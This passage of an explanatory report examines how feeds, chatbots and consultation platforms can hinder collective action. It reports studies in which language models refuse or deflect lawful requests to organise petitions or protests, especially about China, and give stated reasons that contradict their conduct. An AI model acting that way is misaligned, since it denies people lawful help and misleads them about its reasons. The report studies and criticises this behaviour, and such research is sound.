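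Chinese platforms have become less open about what they hide. According to Batke and Edelson, Weibo was "camouflaging" some posts by 2012, so that users believed their posts had gone out when nobody else could see them. WeChat, the country's main messaging app, stopped telling users about censored messages in 2016. Platforms might also hide everything a particular user posts, but Batke and Edelson say nobody has rigorously documented this.

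The best evidence on flooding comes from emails leaked from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) extracted 43,757 posts that people had written for the government while posing as ordinary users. These commentators cheered for China and its revolutionary history, often in coordinated bursts, and avoided controversial subjects. They almost never argued with the government's critics, although journalists and scholars had mostly assumed that they did. King and colleagues estimate that the government produces 448 million such posts a year nationwide, though they extrapolated from a single district. They infer that the aim is to draw attention away from events that could lead to collective action.

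A government can also let people express anger but direct it at selected targets. In *Directed digital dissidence in autocracies* (2023), Jason Gainous, Rongbin Han and two co-authors argue that China's central government directs online dissent towards targets such as local officials, which relieves the pressure on national institutions. They tested the theory with a 2015 survey of more than 2,000 internet users. One chapter, *What Does Directed Digital Dissidence Look Like*, reports that distrust of local government was widespread and support for local protest was common.

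In a review of *Directed Digital Dissidence in Autocracies*, Göbel argues that the book does not make clear whether the central government encourages criticism of local officials or merely tolerates it. Göbel also questions the book's claim that China "wins online", which depends on the finding that visits to blocked websites did less damage to trust in the central government among heavy internet users. Four of the six questions used to measure general internet use concern political content or dealings with government online, so the measure may pick out people who were already receptive to official messages.

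The strategy would also be risky, because people who blame local officials are readier to protest against them, and censors in 2011 tried hardest to hide those protests. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Qin, Strömberg and Wu analysed about 13 billion microblog posts and found that, despite censorship, contact between cities on social media helped protests and strikes spread from one city to another, even though hardly any of the posts explicitly helped people organise.

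### How a feed could do this without deleting anything

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. It typically predicts how likely the user is to like, share or reply to each post, combines these predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. A platform can change that order for any reason, and one that wanted to hinder organising could do so in several steps.

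A platform that wanted to permit criticism but hinder organising would begin by predicting what each post is about. In 2013, King and colleagues wrote that no automated method came close to the accuracy of China's human censors. Language models have since made this much easier. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) labelled political videos by a majority vote of three language models. Where the models found a clear stance, it matched the account's known position 93 per cent of the time, and they did as well in Arabic as in English. A platform could use the same kind of model to pick out an invitation to meet outside the town hall.

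The platform could then downrank the post, which means showing it to fewer people without removing it. Suppose a user reads 30 of the 500 posts available that day, and a call to protest would have come tenth with a ranking score of 0.8. If the platform halves that score, the post might fall to hundredth place. It would still be on its author's page, but this user wouldn't scroll far enough to see it.

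Small limits on resharing can greatly reduce how many people see a post. Suppose 1,000 people see a post, and every 100 viewers bring in another 110 by sharing it. After 20 rounds of sharing, about 64,000 people have seen the post. If the platform makes sharing slightly harder, and every 100 viewers bring in only 88, the total never passes 8,400.

The platform could also show the call only to people who already support the cause. The organisers would get plenty of likes and have no reason to suspect anything, but undecided people would never find out how many supporters there are. The platform could fill the space in their feeds with football or concert clips, which would have the same effect as flooding but require no fake posts.

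Granovetter's model of thresholds shows why partial hiding may be enough. If others can see only a share v of the people taking part, the rule for each round becomes

r(t+1) = F(v × r(t))

where r(t) is again the share acting and F(x) the share with thresholds of x or lower. Take the earlier crowd of 100, with 20 people at each of the thresholds 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first 20 act whatever they see. If the feed shows half of them to everyone else, the people with threshold 10 see ten others and join, and eventually all 100 take part. If the feed shows 45 per cent, they see only nine, and the protest stops at 20 people. Real people also learn about protests from friends and from the street, so a feed would rarely have this much control.

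*Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* (Chen and Zaman, 2024) simulates effects on opinions instead of turnout. Shadow banning means limiting the visibility of a user or post without telling the author. In the simulation, each person's opinion is a number that shifts in response to posts from the accounts they follow. The platform knows everyone's opinions and who follows whom, and calculates which posts to hide from whom. In simulations using the structures of real social networks, the platform could move opinions in a chosen direction, or make people more or less polarised.

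Chen and Zaman also found that such a policy can look neutral. If opinions ran from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, a platform that wanted to move everybody to the right could hide from each user the posts of people slightly to that user's left. Someone at 8 would stop seeing posts by people at 7, and someone at 3 would stop seeing posts by people at 2. The hidden posts would come from both halves of the scale, so an auditor who counted them by side might find nothing wrong. The simulation assumes that people's opinions respond to posts in a fixed way, so it shows what a platform that knew how opinions respond might do, but not how far real opinions would move.

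There is little evidence that any platform has combined these steps to hinder organising. Platforms also have ordinary reasons to reduce visibility. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024), a study of Twitter (now X), mentions spam, repetitive self-promotion and links to competing platforms.

### Why users and auditors struggle to tell

A user can see how many views a post received but not how many it would have received if the platform had ranked it differently. In an American survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, 44 per cent of the people who thought a platform had shadow banned them inferred this from a drop in engagement, and 42 per cent had looked for their posts from a second account. Checking from a second account can reveal that the platform has hidden a post completely, but not that the post now reaches half as many strangers.

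Researchers can also get this wrong. Ibrahim and Girmay recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 accounts in April 2026. The accounts took opposing sides on Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, or ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. When the researchers treated every hourly reading as separate evidence, they found an apparently overwhelming difference in reach between the two sides on Israel and Palestine. The calculated probability of it arising by chance was less than 1 in 10^140.

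The difference disappeared when the researchers counted each account once. A video's views at three o'clock are almost the same as its views at two o'clock, so thousands of hourly readings contain little more information than one. To check this explanation, they assigned the accounts to sides at random, which removed any real effect of political stance. The hourly method still produced a significant difference 95 per cent of the time. The typical pro-Palestinian account also had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one, and posted mostly in Arabic.

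The audit is good evidence against very large suppression on two of the three subjects, but suppression could still be substantial. Ibrahim and Girmay measured the gap in reach with Cliff's delta, which compares every account on one side with every account on the other. It is the proportion of pairs in which the first account has more reach, minus the proportion in which it has less. They could rule out gaps larger than about 0.5, the level at which one side's account would have more reach in three out of four pairs.

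Halving a side's reach could easily produce a smaller gap than that. Suppose views per follower follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with about a third of accounts getting either more than 4.5 times the typical figure or less than about 22% of it. Halving one side's reach would then give a delta of only about 0.26. In the threshold example, hiding slightly more than half of the participants was enough to stop a protest.

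### TikTok, Meta and the question of purpose

According to Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026), Gavin Newsom, California's governor, accused TikTok in January 2026 of suppressing criticism of Trump and opened a review of whether it had broken state law. Days earlier, the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had set up a majority American-owned joint venture to avoid a US ban. WEDU, a public broadcaster, reported that for several hours the state senator Scott Wiener had been unable to share a post about ICE.

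TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Middle Tennessee State University's website reported that the failure had made some videos appear to have no views when people had watched them. A fault like that would affect cooking videos as well as videos about Trump, so a fair test would compare the two during the same hours.

Newsom's office said it had confirmed instances of suppression, according to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*. Users had also complained that they could not send private messages containing the word "Epstein". If those messages failed while others sent at the same time did not, a general outage would be a poor explanation. This would show that a filter had blocked a word in messages, but not that the feed had buried political videos.

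The April audit can't settle what happened in January. It also had relevant videos about ICE from only 11 accounts, too few to draw a conclusion about one of the main complaints.

Showing that a feed gives one side less reach does not prove a political purpose. Huszár and colleagues (2022, cited in Ibrahim and Girmay) compared Twitter users whose feeds used its ranking algorithm with a random group that Twitter had kept on a feed without it. They found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries. An algorithm designed to maximise likes and replies could do this without anyone at the company intending it. To show purpose, investigators need other evidence, such as instructions to staff or a rule that applies to only one side's protests. The Zhanggong emails were persuasive because they included the commentators' reports on their assignments.

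When a platform withholds posts on a government's order, the cause of the restriction is clear. *State & Geopolitical Censorship on Twitter (X)* (2025) studied accounts whose posts the platform had withheld at a government's demand. Their engagement and follower growth fell most when most of their audience lived in that government's country.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, openly reduced political content. In 2021 it began showing less on Facebook, saying that users wanted less. In 2024 Instagram and its sister app Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts that a user didn't follow, unless the user opted in. In January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta announced that it would phase political content back in on all three. Meta may have had political reasons for the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

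The Instagram rule made no distinction between left and right, but it probably affected new groups more than established ones. A party with two million followers could still reach them all, while a new campaign with 200 followers needed recommendations to reach strangers. Such a rule can therefore protect established groups from new ones, even if nobody designed it to.

### What happens when researchers change the feed?

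Experiments on real feeds have found smaller effects on attitudes than the simulation might suggest. Around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. As Ibrahim and Girmay note, this substantially changed what people saw but barely moved their attitudes. In a related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news and knew less about the news afterwards, but their political opinions did not measurably change.

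That combination matters for organising. Someone who never hears about a demonstration cannot join it, whatever they think of the cause.

Two newer experiments on X did find effects on attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 1,256 people during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers did not need X's cooperation, and they removed no posts from the site.

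*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which nearly 5,000 active American users spent seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views of the criminal investigations into Trump. They also began following conservative activists. People who switched the ranked feed off did not move back, apparently because they kept following the accounts it had led them to, so turning off a feed may not undo its effects. The results apply to the 2023 algorithm, which X has since changed.

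None of these experiments tested whether a feed can stop people from organising, and experiments of this design would probably miss such an effect. They change the feeds of a few thousand scattered people, whose friends keep their usual feeds and can still tell them about a protest. If a platform hid the protest from a whole town, those friends would not see it either.

The closest evidence is older and concerns voting. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had already voted. Bond and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, found that these users were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder. The same reminder without the friends' faces had no effect. Seeing that others had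 taken part therefore made a small difference to each person, but the researchers estimate that it added several hundred thousand votes nationwide. Voting is legal and safe, so the effect on a risky protest could be larger or smaller.

### Ranking that rewards agreement across groups

If feeds that reward likes and replies spread hostility, a platform could instead reward posts that people on different sides approve of. Designers call this bridging-based ranking. The best-known working example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes to correct or explain posts and rate one another's notes. The system estimates each rating as

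rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where μ is the average rating. If only left-wing raters like a note, the formula attributes their approval to the last term, the match between their viewpoint and the note's. The note's helpfulness score rises only when people who usually disagree both rate it well, and X displays the note once that score is high enough.

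The main objection to such ranking is that it may bury a minority's justified anger. Suppose a town has 1,000 users, 100 of whom live downwind of a factory. The table compares three posts under two rules. One counts approvals, and the other multiplies the approval rates of the two groups.

| Post | Downwind residents who approve | Others who approve | Total approvals | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
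| Our children are ill, come to the town hall on Saturday | 90% | 10% | 180 | 0.09 |
| The council should publish the emissions data | 80% | 60% | 620 | 0.48 |
| The factory's summer fair was lovely | 20% | 70% | 650 | 0.14 |

The agreement rule ranks the call to the town hall last, although nearly all the people best placed to know about the pollution approve of the call. The other 900 people may disapprove only because the smoke doesn't reach them. Community Notes has a similar weakness, since most of the notes volunteers write never get enough agreement to appear, and an accurate note can fail for the same reason.

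Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, who helped develop the idea, reply in *Bridging Systems* (2023) that the aim is to make room for productive conflict, not to eliminate it. The table gives them some support. Counting approvals puts the summer fair first, while the agreement rule puts the demand for emissions data first, and that demand could help the downwind residents a lot. The call to the town hall comes last under both rules, so the agreement rule isn't what buried it.

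The reply works better for persuasion than for organising. The 100 downwind residents probably need support from some of the other 900 to get the council to act, and a post that both groups approve of is a good way to start. But to fill the town hall on Saturday, they mainly need to reach one another, whether or not the other residents approve. A platform could rank posts by agreement for the town as a whole and still show the 100 residents each other's posts, but only if it treats an invitation to neighbours differently from an argument meant for everyone.

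## Do chatbots steer people away from collective action?

A resident downwind of a factory who wants to invite neighbors to a town hall may well ask a chatbot for help writing the invitation. The chatbot might write it, refuse, give an answer too vague to use, or persuade the person to drop the idea. Most of the evidence concerns refusals and vague answers.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) put 216 political requests to ten language models. In every request, an "ordinary citizen" wanted help with something lawful and nonviolent. Four models came from American companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, one from each country, were small models that anyone can download and run.

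The requests covered 18 policies, such as minimum wages, pension reform and voter ID. For each policy, the researchers varied whether the citizen supported or opposed the government's position. They also varied whether the citizen wanted to organise other people, for example through a petition, strike or public meeting, or to write something alone, such as an opinion piece for local newspapers. Finally, they set the requests in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Zhengzhou and Qingdao became Lisbon and Porto, or Ashland and Westbrook. Because nothing else changed, the task itself cannot be the reason if a model helps in Lisbon and refuses in Zhengzhou.

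The table shows the percentage of requests that each group of models refused in English. The last two columns average over all three settings.

| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented country | Organising | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small downloadable | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

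The Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the cities were Chinese. They refused about as often for foreign places as for invented ones, so the effect comes from naming China rather than from naming a real place.

The chatbots also refused 53.7 per cent of requests to organise others in support of a government policy, compared with 23.6 per cent of requests to express support for it. For opponents of the policy, the figures were 65.7 and 41.7 per cent. The chatbots therefore refused requests to organise support more often than requests to express opposition. Similarly, King and colleagues found in 2013 that Chinese censors removed posts about collective events whichever side the writer took.

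But those censors left most criticism online, while the models refused about 42 per cent of requests to write criticism alone. Three of the four models could usually distinguish such criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, they labelled the criticism correctly 95 per cent of the time. The fourth, Doubao, often refused even to classify requests about organising in China.

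Liu and colleagues suggest that companies may refuse too much because helping with the wrong request could harm them more than refusing a harmless one. They point out that this is bad for a government that tolerates criticism in order to learn from it. A citizen who cannot get help with a newspaper article may still phone the 12345 hotline, and the government would then hear the complaint in private.

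The averages also hide large differences between the Chinese-developed models.

| Model | Refused, China | Refused, foreign country | Extra refusals for organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 points |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 points |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 points |

DeepSeek showed no sign of treating organising more strictly than opinion, but it refused nearly everything about China, so it could hardly have refused requests about organising much more often. The other three models were stricter about organising, and all four were much stricter about China.

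Some of the effect of organising may be unrelated to politics. The researchers included a few apolitical requests, such as arranging a charity book drive, and the Chinese-developed models refused organising more often here too, by 8 points. The effect was about 19 points larger for political requests, but with only four models, that difference could be due to chance.

The US-developed models refused far less, but their refusals followed a similar pattern. Almost all of them concerned organising in China. The published percentages imply that these models refused about 45 per cent of such requests and none about foreign democracies. They also refused requests to organise more often than requests to express an opinion, by about 7 percentage points for the government's supporters and 22 for its opponents.

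### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Liu and colleagues asked Kimi to help organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city, and it gave a detailed plan. When they substituted Chinese cities, Kimi replied that citizens in China have the right to express their opinions in accordance with the law, and pointed the user to official channels. This is deflection, a reply that neither refuses nor helps. A user who followed the advice might complain alone at a petition office like F District's instead of collecting signatures.

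Liu and colleagues classed 23.0 per cent of the Chinese-developed models' answers to political requests in Chinese as deflections, compared with 2.2 per cent of their answers in English. Deflections gave some of the help requested, but it was hedged or incomplete. The study counted replies that offered only official channels as refusals, so the 23 per cent leaves out some replies like Kimi's. Some deflections may still have been useful, so 23 per cent is not the share of users who got no help.

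Counting only refusals would classify all these answers as help. In Chinese, the models refused requests about China about 18 percentage points more often than the same requests about a foreign country. When the researchers also counted partial answers as failures to help, the gap grew to 32 points. That is still only about half the 62-point gap in English, so deflection does not fully explain why the models seemed less restrictive about China in Chinese than in English.

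A better audit would check what the user ends up with, because a long, polite reply could still leave out what they need to organize. For a petition, that might be a clear demand, the name of the person who can grant it, a form for signatures and a plan for collecting them.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) dealt with a similar problem in models' answers to factual questions. Pan and Xu asked each of nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times per question. Many of the questions were about protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government censors. Their test for refusals looked for typical phrases in replies below a certain length and would miss a long evasive answer, so they also measured the length of the answers and whether they left out the essential facts.

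When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the questions, while the five from outside China refused no more than 3 per cent. DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent, and about 22 per cent of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the models from outside China. Two other Chinese models were within that range, at about 8 per cent.

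Some of the inaccurate answers were invented. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Others were closer to deflection. When asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites. Someone who gets such an answer may not realise that anything is missing, while a refusal at least makes it clear that they need to look elsewhere.

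That difference could make deflection more effective than refusal at discouraging people, but neither study measured what users did next. A person who received Kimi's reply might have written to the petition office, asked another chatbot, or written the petition unaided. The Chinese-language results in Liu and colleagues' study are also preliminary. Two AI reviewers classified the answers, and the researchers had not yet settled the cases that the two classified differently.

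### Flyers about ten countries' leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a broader test. The Board is an independent body that Meta created and funded to rule on hard content moderation cases. In March 2026 it asked ten models seven questions about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

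Two of the questions were requests for critical material. One was for a flyer criticising, for example, the king or the government, and mentioned a protest in the country. The other was for a satirical limerick. The models refused 34 per cent of these requests when they were about the restrictive places and 14 per cent when they were about the permissive ones, though rates varied widely between models. They refused flyers more often than limericks, which suggests that a connection with protest made refusal more likely.

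| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board sent every request from Australia, where all this material is legal. It points out that people in Brisbane who wanted to protest against events in Saudi Arabia might get less help than those protesting against events in Britain.

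The Board also asked for a yes or no answer on whether there were good reasons to join a protest. This question comes closest to testing whether models advise people against collective action. When they gave a clear answer, the models were more likely to answer no for the restrictive places. Both DeepSeek models always answered no for the Chinese authorities. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57 per cent mentioned risk in their explanation, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 such answers for permissive places.

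A warning about risk can be good advice, since someone who insults the Thai king may go to prison. But the models were asked whether there were good reasons to protest, and there can be good reasons to protest even when it is dangerous. Llama 4 Maverick often advised against protesting in restrictive countries, but whenever it gave an opinion on supporting those countries' authorities, it advised against that too. A person who followed both pieces of advice would oppose the government but stay at home, like the hidden opponents in Kuran's account of revolutions. The Board's prompts invited the models to explain their reasoning, but most of the clear answers were a single word, so a user would often have seen no discussion of the danger or the cause.

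Developers have said little about the findings. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to requests from Fortune. On the day the study came out, Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press had also written to several companies and received no immediate reply.

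According to Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the Board is trying to extend its influence beyond Meta, so it has its own interest in the subject. Still, it does not seem to have favoured Meta, its founder, since Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had one of the larger gaps in the study.

Both the Board and Liu and colleagues sent requests directly to the underlying models, not through the apps that most people use. The Board also switched off the additional safety filters that the hosting companies offered. The apps may refuse more or less often, and newer models may behave differently.

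### Why do the models do this?

Chinese law is an obvious explanation for the Chinese-developed models' refusals. Pan and Xu report that, under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it launches an AI service with "the capacity for social mobilization". ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in their study, came out before those rules took effect, but it also came from an academic background, which might explain why it refused less. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality or caution cannot explain all of it. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

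The American models also refused many requests for help organising in China, even though their developers don't need Beijing's approval to launch a product in the United States. Something other than Chinese regulation of the developer can therefore produce at least a weaker version of the pattern.

Training data is one possible cause. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state-controlled media in a large public dataset used to train language models. The researchers trained an older Llama model further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Nearly 80 per cent of the time, its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than those of the original model. This shows how a government's influence over its own press can affect a foreign model without anyone asking the developer for anything. But the experiment tested how a model describes China, and a model that describes a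 government favourably may still help its citizens organise.

Developers also train models to avoid putting people in danger, which might make the models more likely to decline requests about protests in countries that imprison protesters. The models often gave danger as the reason for declining. The Board warns against believing such explanations, which can contradict what the models do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about Turkey's president on the grounds that it could not target any world leader, "regardless of country", but it made all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

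Law and danger don't easily explain the Board's results for Taiwan. Taiwan protects free speech, but the models refused more requests for critical material about it than about any of the other four permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan and 7.5 per cent of those about the other four. Turkey, by contrast, prosecutes people for insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick produced every flyer about him that the Board requested. The models may have learned to treat certain subjects as sensitive, especially China's disputes, regardless of the law in each country.

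Governments could also be asking companies directly to change their chatbots. To find out, the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 public bodies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, reports that 15 of them replied and none supplied the information. Many said they held no such information or had no relevant policy. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding any, and India's Election Commission cited trade secrets. The Board had not classed any of the five countries as restrictive, so even full answers would not have explained the refusals about China or Thailand.

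### Could a chatbot calm people down?

The officials in Lakeville kept talking until the caller was satisfied. A chatbot could do this for thousands of callers at once, and there is now good evidence that chatbots can change people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent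 supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

Most of the advantage seems to have come from how many arguments and facts the AI could supply quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. These results don't show that AI would be good at soothing someone whose air is polluted.

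The same ability can mobilise people. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chatbots got people to sign petitions. Whether a chatbot calms or mobilises people therefore depends heavily on its operator's instructions.

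These experiments measured opinions and donations. They did not test whether a chatbot can make an aggrieved person less willing to act, which can happen without any change of opinion. A caller in Lakeville could hang up still certain that the factory was poisoning the air, but decide to wait for the bureau. A chatbot that promised to pass on a complaint might have the same effect. To measure it, researchers would have to ask people what they planned to do about the grievance and later find out whether they did it.

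### What if nobody mentions a protest?

In the tests of refusals, the user had already decided to organise or had heard about a protest, but most people with a grievance start with a vaguer question. A tenant whose heating has failed might just ask what to do. The chatbot could suggest a firm letter to the landlord, a call to the council or a portable heater. It could also suggest asking the neighbours whether their heating has failed too.

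Advice to act alone is often best. If one tenant's boiler is broken, a letter may get it repaired within days, and a tenants' campaign would be unnecessary. But if the landlord has cut off heating to the whole building, each tenant has a stronger case with the others than alone. A chatbot that never mentions acting together would leave them separate, even if it never refused a request. The same would happen to the buyers of 300 unfinished flats if each received excellent advice, but only on suing under their own contract.

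The results on refusals don't show how often chatbots steer people away from collective action. The models from American companies refused none of the requests for help organising in foreign democracies, so a tenant in Lyon who asks one of them for help with a petition will probably get it, but the chatbot might not suggest one unprompted. Researchers could test this by describing the same grievance with and without signs that other people share it, then checking whether the advice changes. They could also compare the chatbot's advice with an experienced housing adviser's, since recommending more collective action is not always better.

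### When AI helps dissidents speak

AI has also helped people oppose governments that punish dissent. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in 2024, appearing on camera became dangerous for journalists. They responded with Operación Retuit, in which computer-generated presenters called La Chama and El Pana read news about detentions and protests. Malý and Staunæs explain in *Synthetic dissidents* that journalists still found the sources and checked the facts, but the broadcasts no longer identified them to the police.

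In Belarus, the opposition put forward a chatbot called Yas Gaspadar as a "candidate" in a tightly controlled election. It answered questions and voiced grievances, but nobody expected it to take office. The opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya wrote that it was more real than any of the regime's candidates and that "he cannot be arrested".

Ordinary chatbots can also help people organise, though less dramatically. Kimi's plan for the Canadian petition would have saved an inexperienced organiser some work, and the Chinese-developed models carried out about three quarters of the requests about foreign democracies. Established parties and unions already have people who know how to write a leaflet or run a meeting. People with no organisation behind them probably gain the most from a chatbot that will help anyone with these tasks, and lose the most when it refuses.

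Malý and Staunæs acknowledge that artificial presenters and candidates protect speech more than they help people coordinate. A government can also create false opposition figures of its own or claim that all dissent is artificial. La Chama could do more than Yas Gaspadar to help people find one another, because Venezuelans who watch it report on a protest at least learn that other people turned up, while Belarusians who chat with Yas Gaspadar don't learn how many others have brought it the same complaint.

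## When does an AI-run public consultation absorb opposition?

People who take a grievance to a chatbot can't see how many others share it, but a public consultation could show them, because it collects many people's views on one plan and usually ends with a published summary. Many governments now use consultation platforms, which are online systems that gather, group and summarise public views for a decision-maker. Whoever runs one has to choose the question, recruit participants, guide the discussion, group the views, summarise them and respond to them. Opposition can get lost at each step, whether or not AI is used.

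### Choosing the question

Moscow's city government can keep opposition out of its online polls before anyone votes. The mayor's office launched Active Citizen, a polling website and app, in 2014. Gritsenko and Indukaev (2021), in *Digitalising City Governance in Russia*, studied 763 citywide polls from the next five years. The city picks every question and answer option, and residents cannot add their own, though almost every poll lets them reply that experts should decide. Active Citizen mostly counts votes, which takes no AI, but an AI system that analysed the results could not find objections that users had no way to enter.

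Users cast 75.6 million votes in these polls. About 5.1 million concerned rules for living in the city, such as parking charges or the hours for noisy building work, while 9.9 million concerned the programmes of festivals and fairs. During roughly the same period, residents sent 68,300 written appeals to the city's parliament, and 11 per cent of those were about citizens' rights and law and order, subjects on which the platform ran no polls.

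The city also used Active Citizen in a much more serious dispute in 2017, over its plan to demolish many of its old five-storey blocks and rehouse the flat owners. Federal law required the owners in each building to decide at a meeting in person, with at least half of them present. The city let them vote through Active Citizen instead. At first it planned to count non-voters as supporters, but it later dropped that rule. One owner who had fought to save his building told the researchers that talking face to face was essential to winning over his neighbours. The online yes-or-no vote replaced the meeting where owners could have had those conversations. The evidence comes from interviews and residents' accounts, so it doesn't show how many buildings would have decided differently at a meeting.

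Even a poll as tightly controlled as this can help opponents by giving them a result they can hold the city to. In 2014 the education department asked parents to choose one holiday timetable for all Moscow schools, which until then had chosen their own. The vote split almost evenly between two timetables, and the department let each school choose between them. A few years later it tried to shorten the holidays under one of the timetables without holding a vote. More than 100,000 people signed a petition arguing that parents had voted for the existing system, and the department gave way.

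### Recruiting people

More than six million people have joined Active Citizen, according to ICT.Moscow, a website about the city's technology projects, and about 200,000 of them, around 3 per cent, take part in an average citywide poll, so it matters a lot who votes. Users earn points for voting that they can exchange for metro rides or museum tickets. Gritsenko and Indukaev cite an analysis by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, which found that many users had rated improvements to more parks across Moscow than they had probably visited.

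People who vote to earn points can outvote a committed minority without meaning to. Some Muscovites want the city to leave dead leaves on the ground in autumn, but they have lost every poll on it. Most voters apparently had no strong view and chose the existing practice. The city can then say that the public supports clearing the leaves, even though much of the public may not mind either way.

A government can also infer what people want from their social media posts, without recruiting participants. Filatova argues in *The Impact of E-Participation on Decision-Making Process* that this turns citizens from participants in politics into objects of management. In Russia, this practice has coincided with more central control. The federal government announced a single Feedback Platform in 2020, and 41 regional and city participation channels closed during 2021. Of these, 34 had offered complaints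 or voting, which the federal platform also provides. The total number of regional and city channels recovered slightly by 2023.

*Electronic citizen participation in Russia* (Kabanov, Chugunov and Panfilov, 2025) traces the preference for individual complaints and votes to design choices made between 2009 and 2012, when officials still spoke of electronic democracy. The officials who made those choices may not have wanted to keep citizens apart, but their successors inherited a system that gave citizens few ways to discuss issues with one another.

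### Guiding the discussion

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. It works as follows:

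1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them.
3. Software treats these predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election and passes on the drafts that do best. The participants rank those themselves and see the winner.
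4. Each participant privately criticises the winning statement.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

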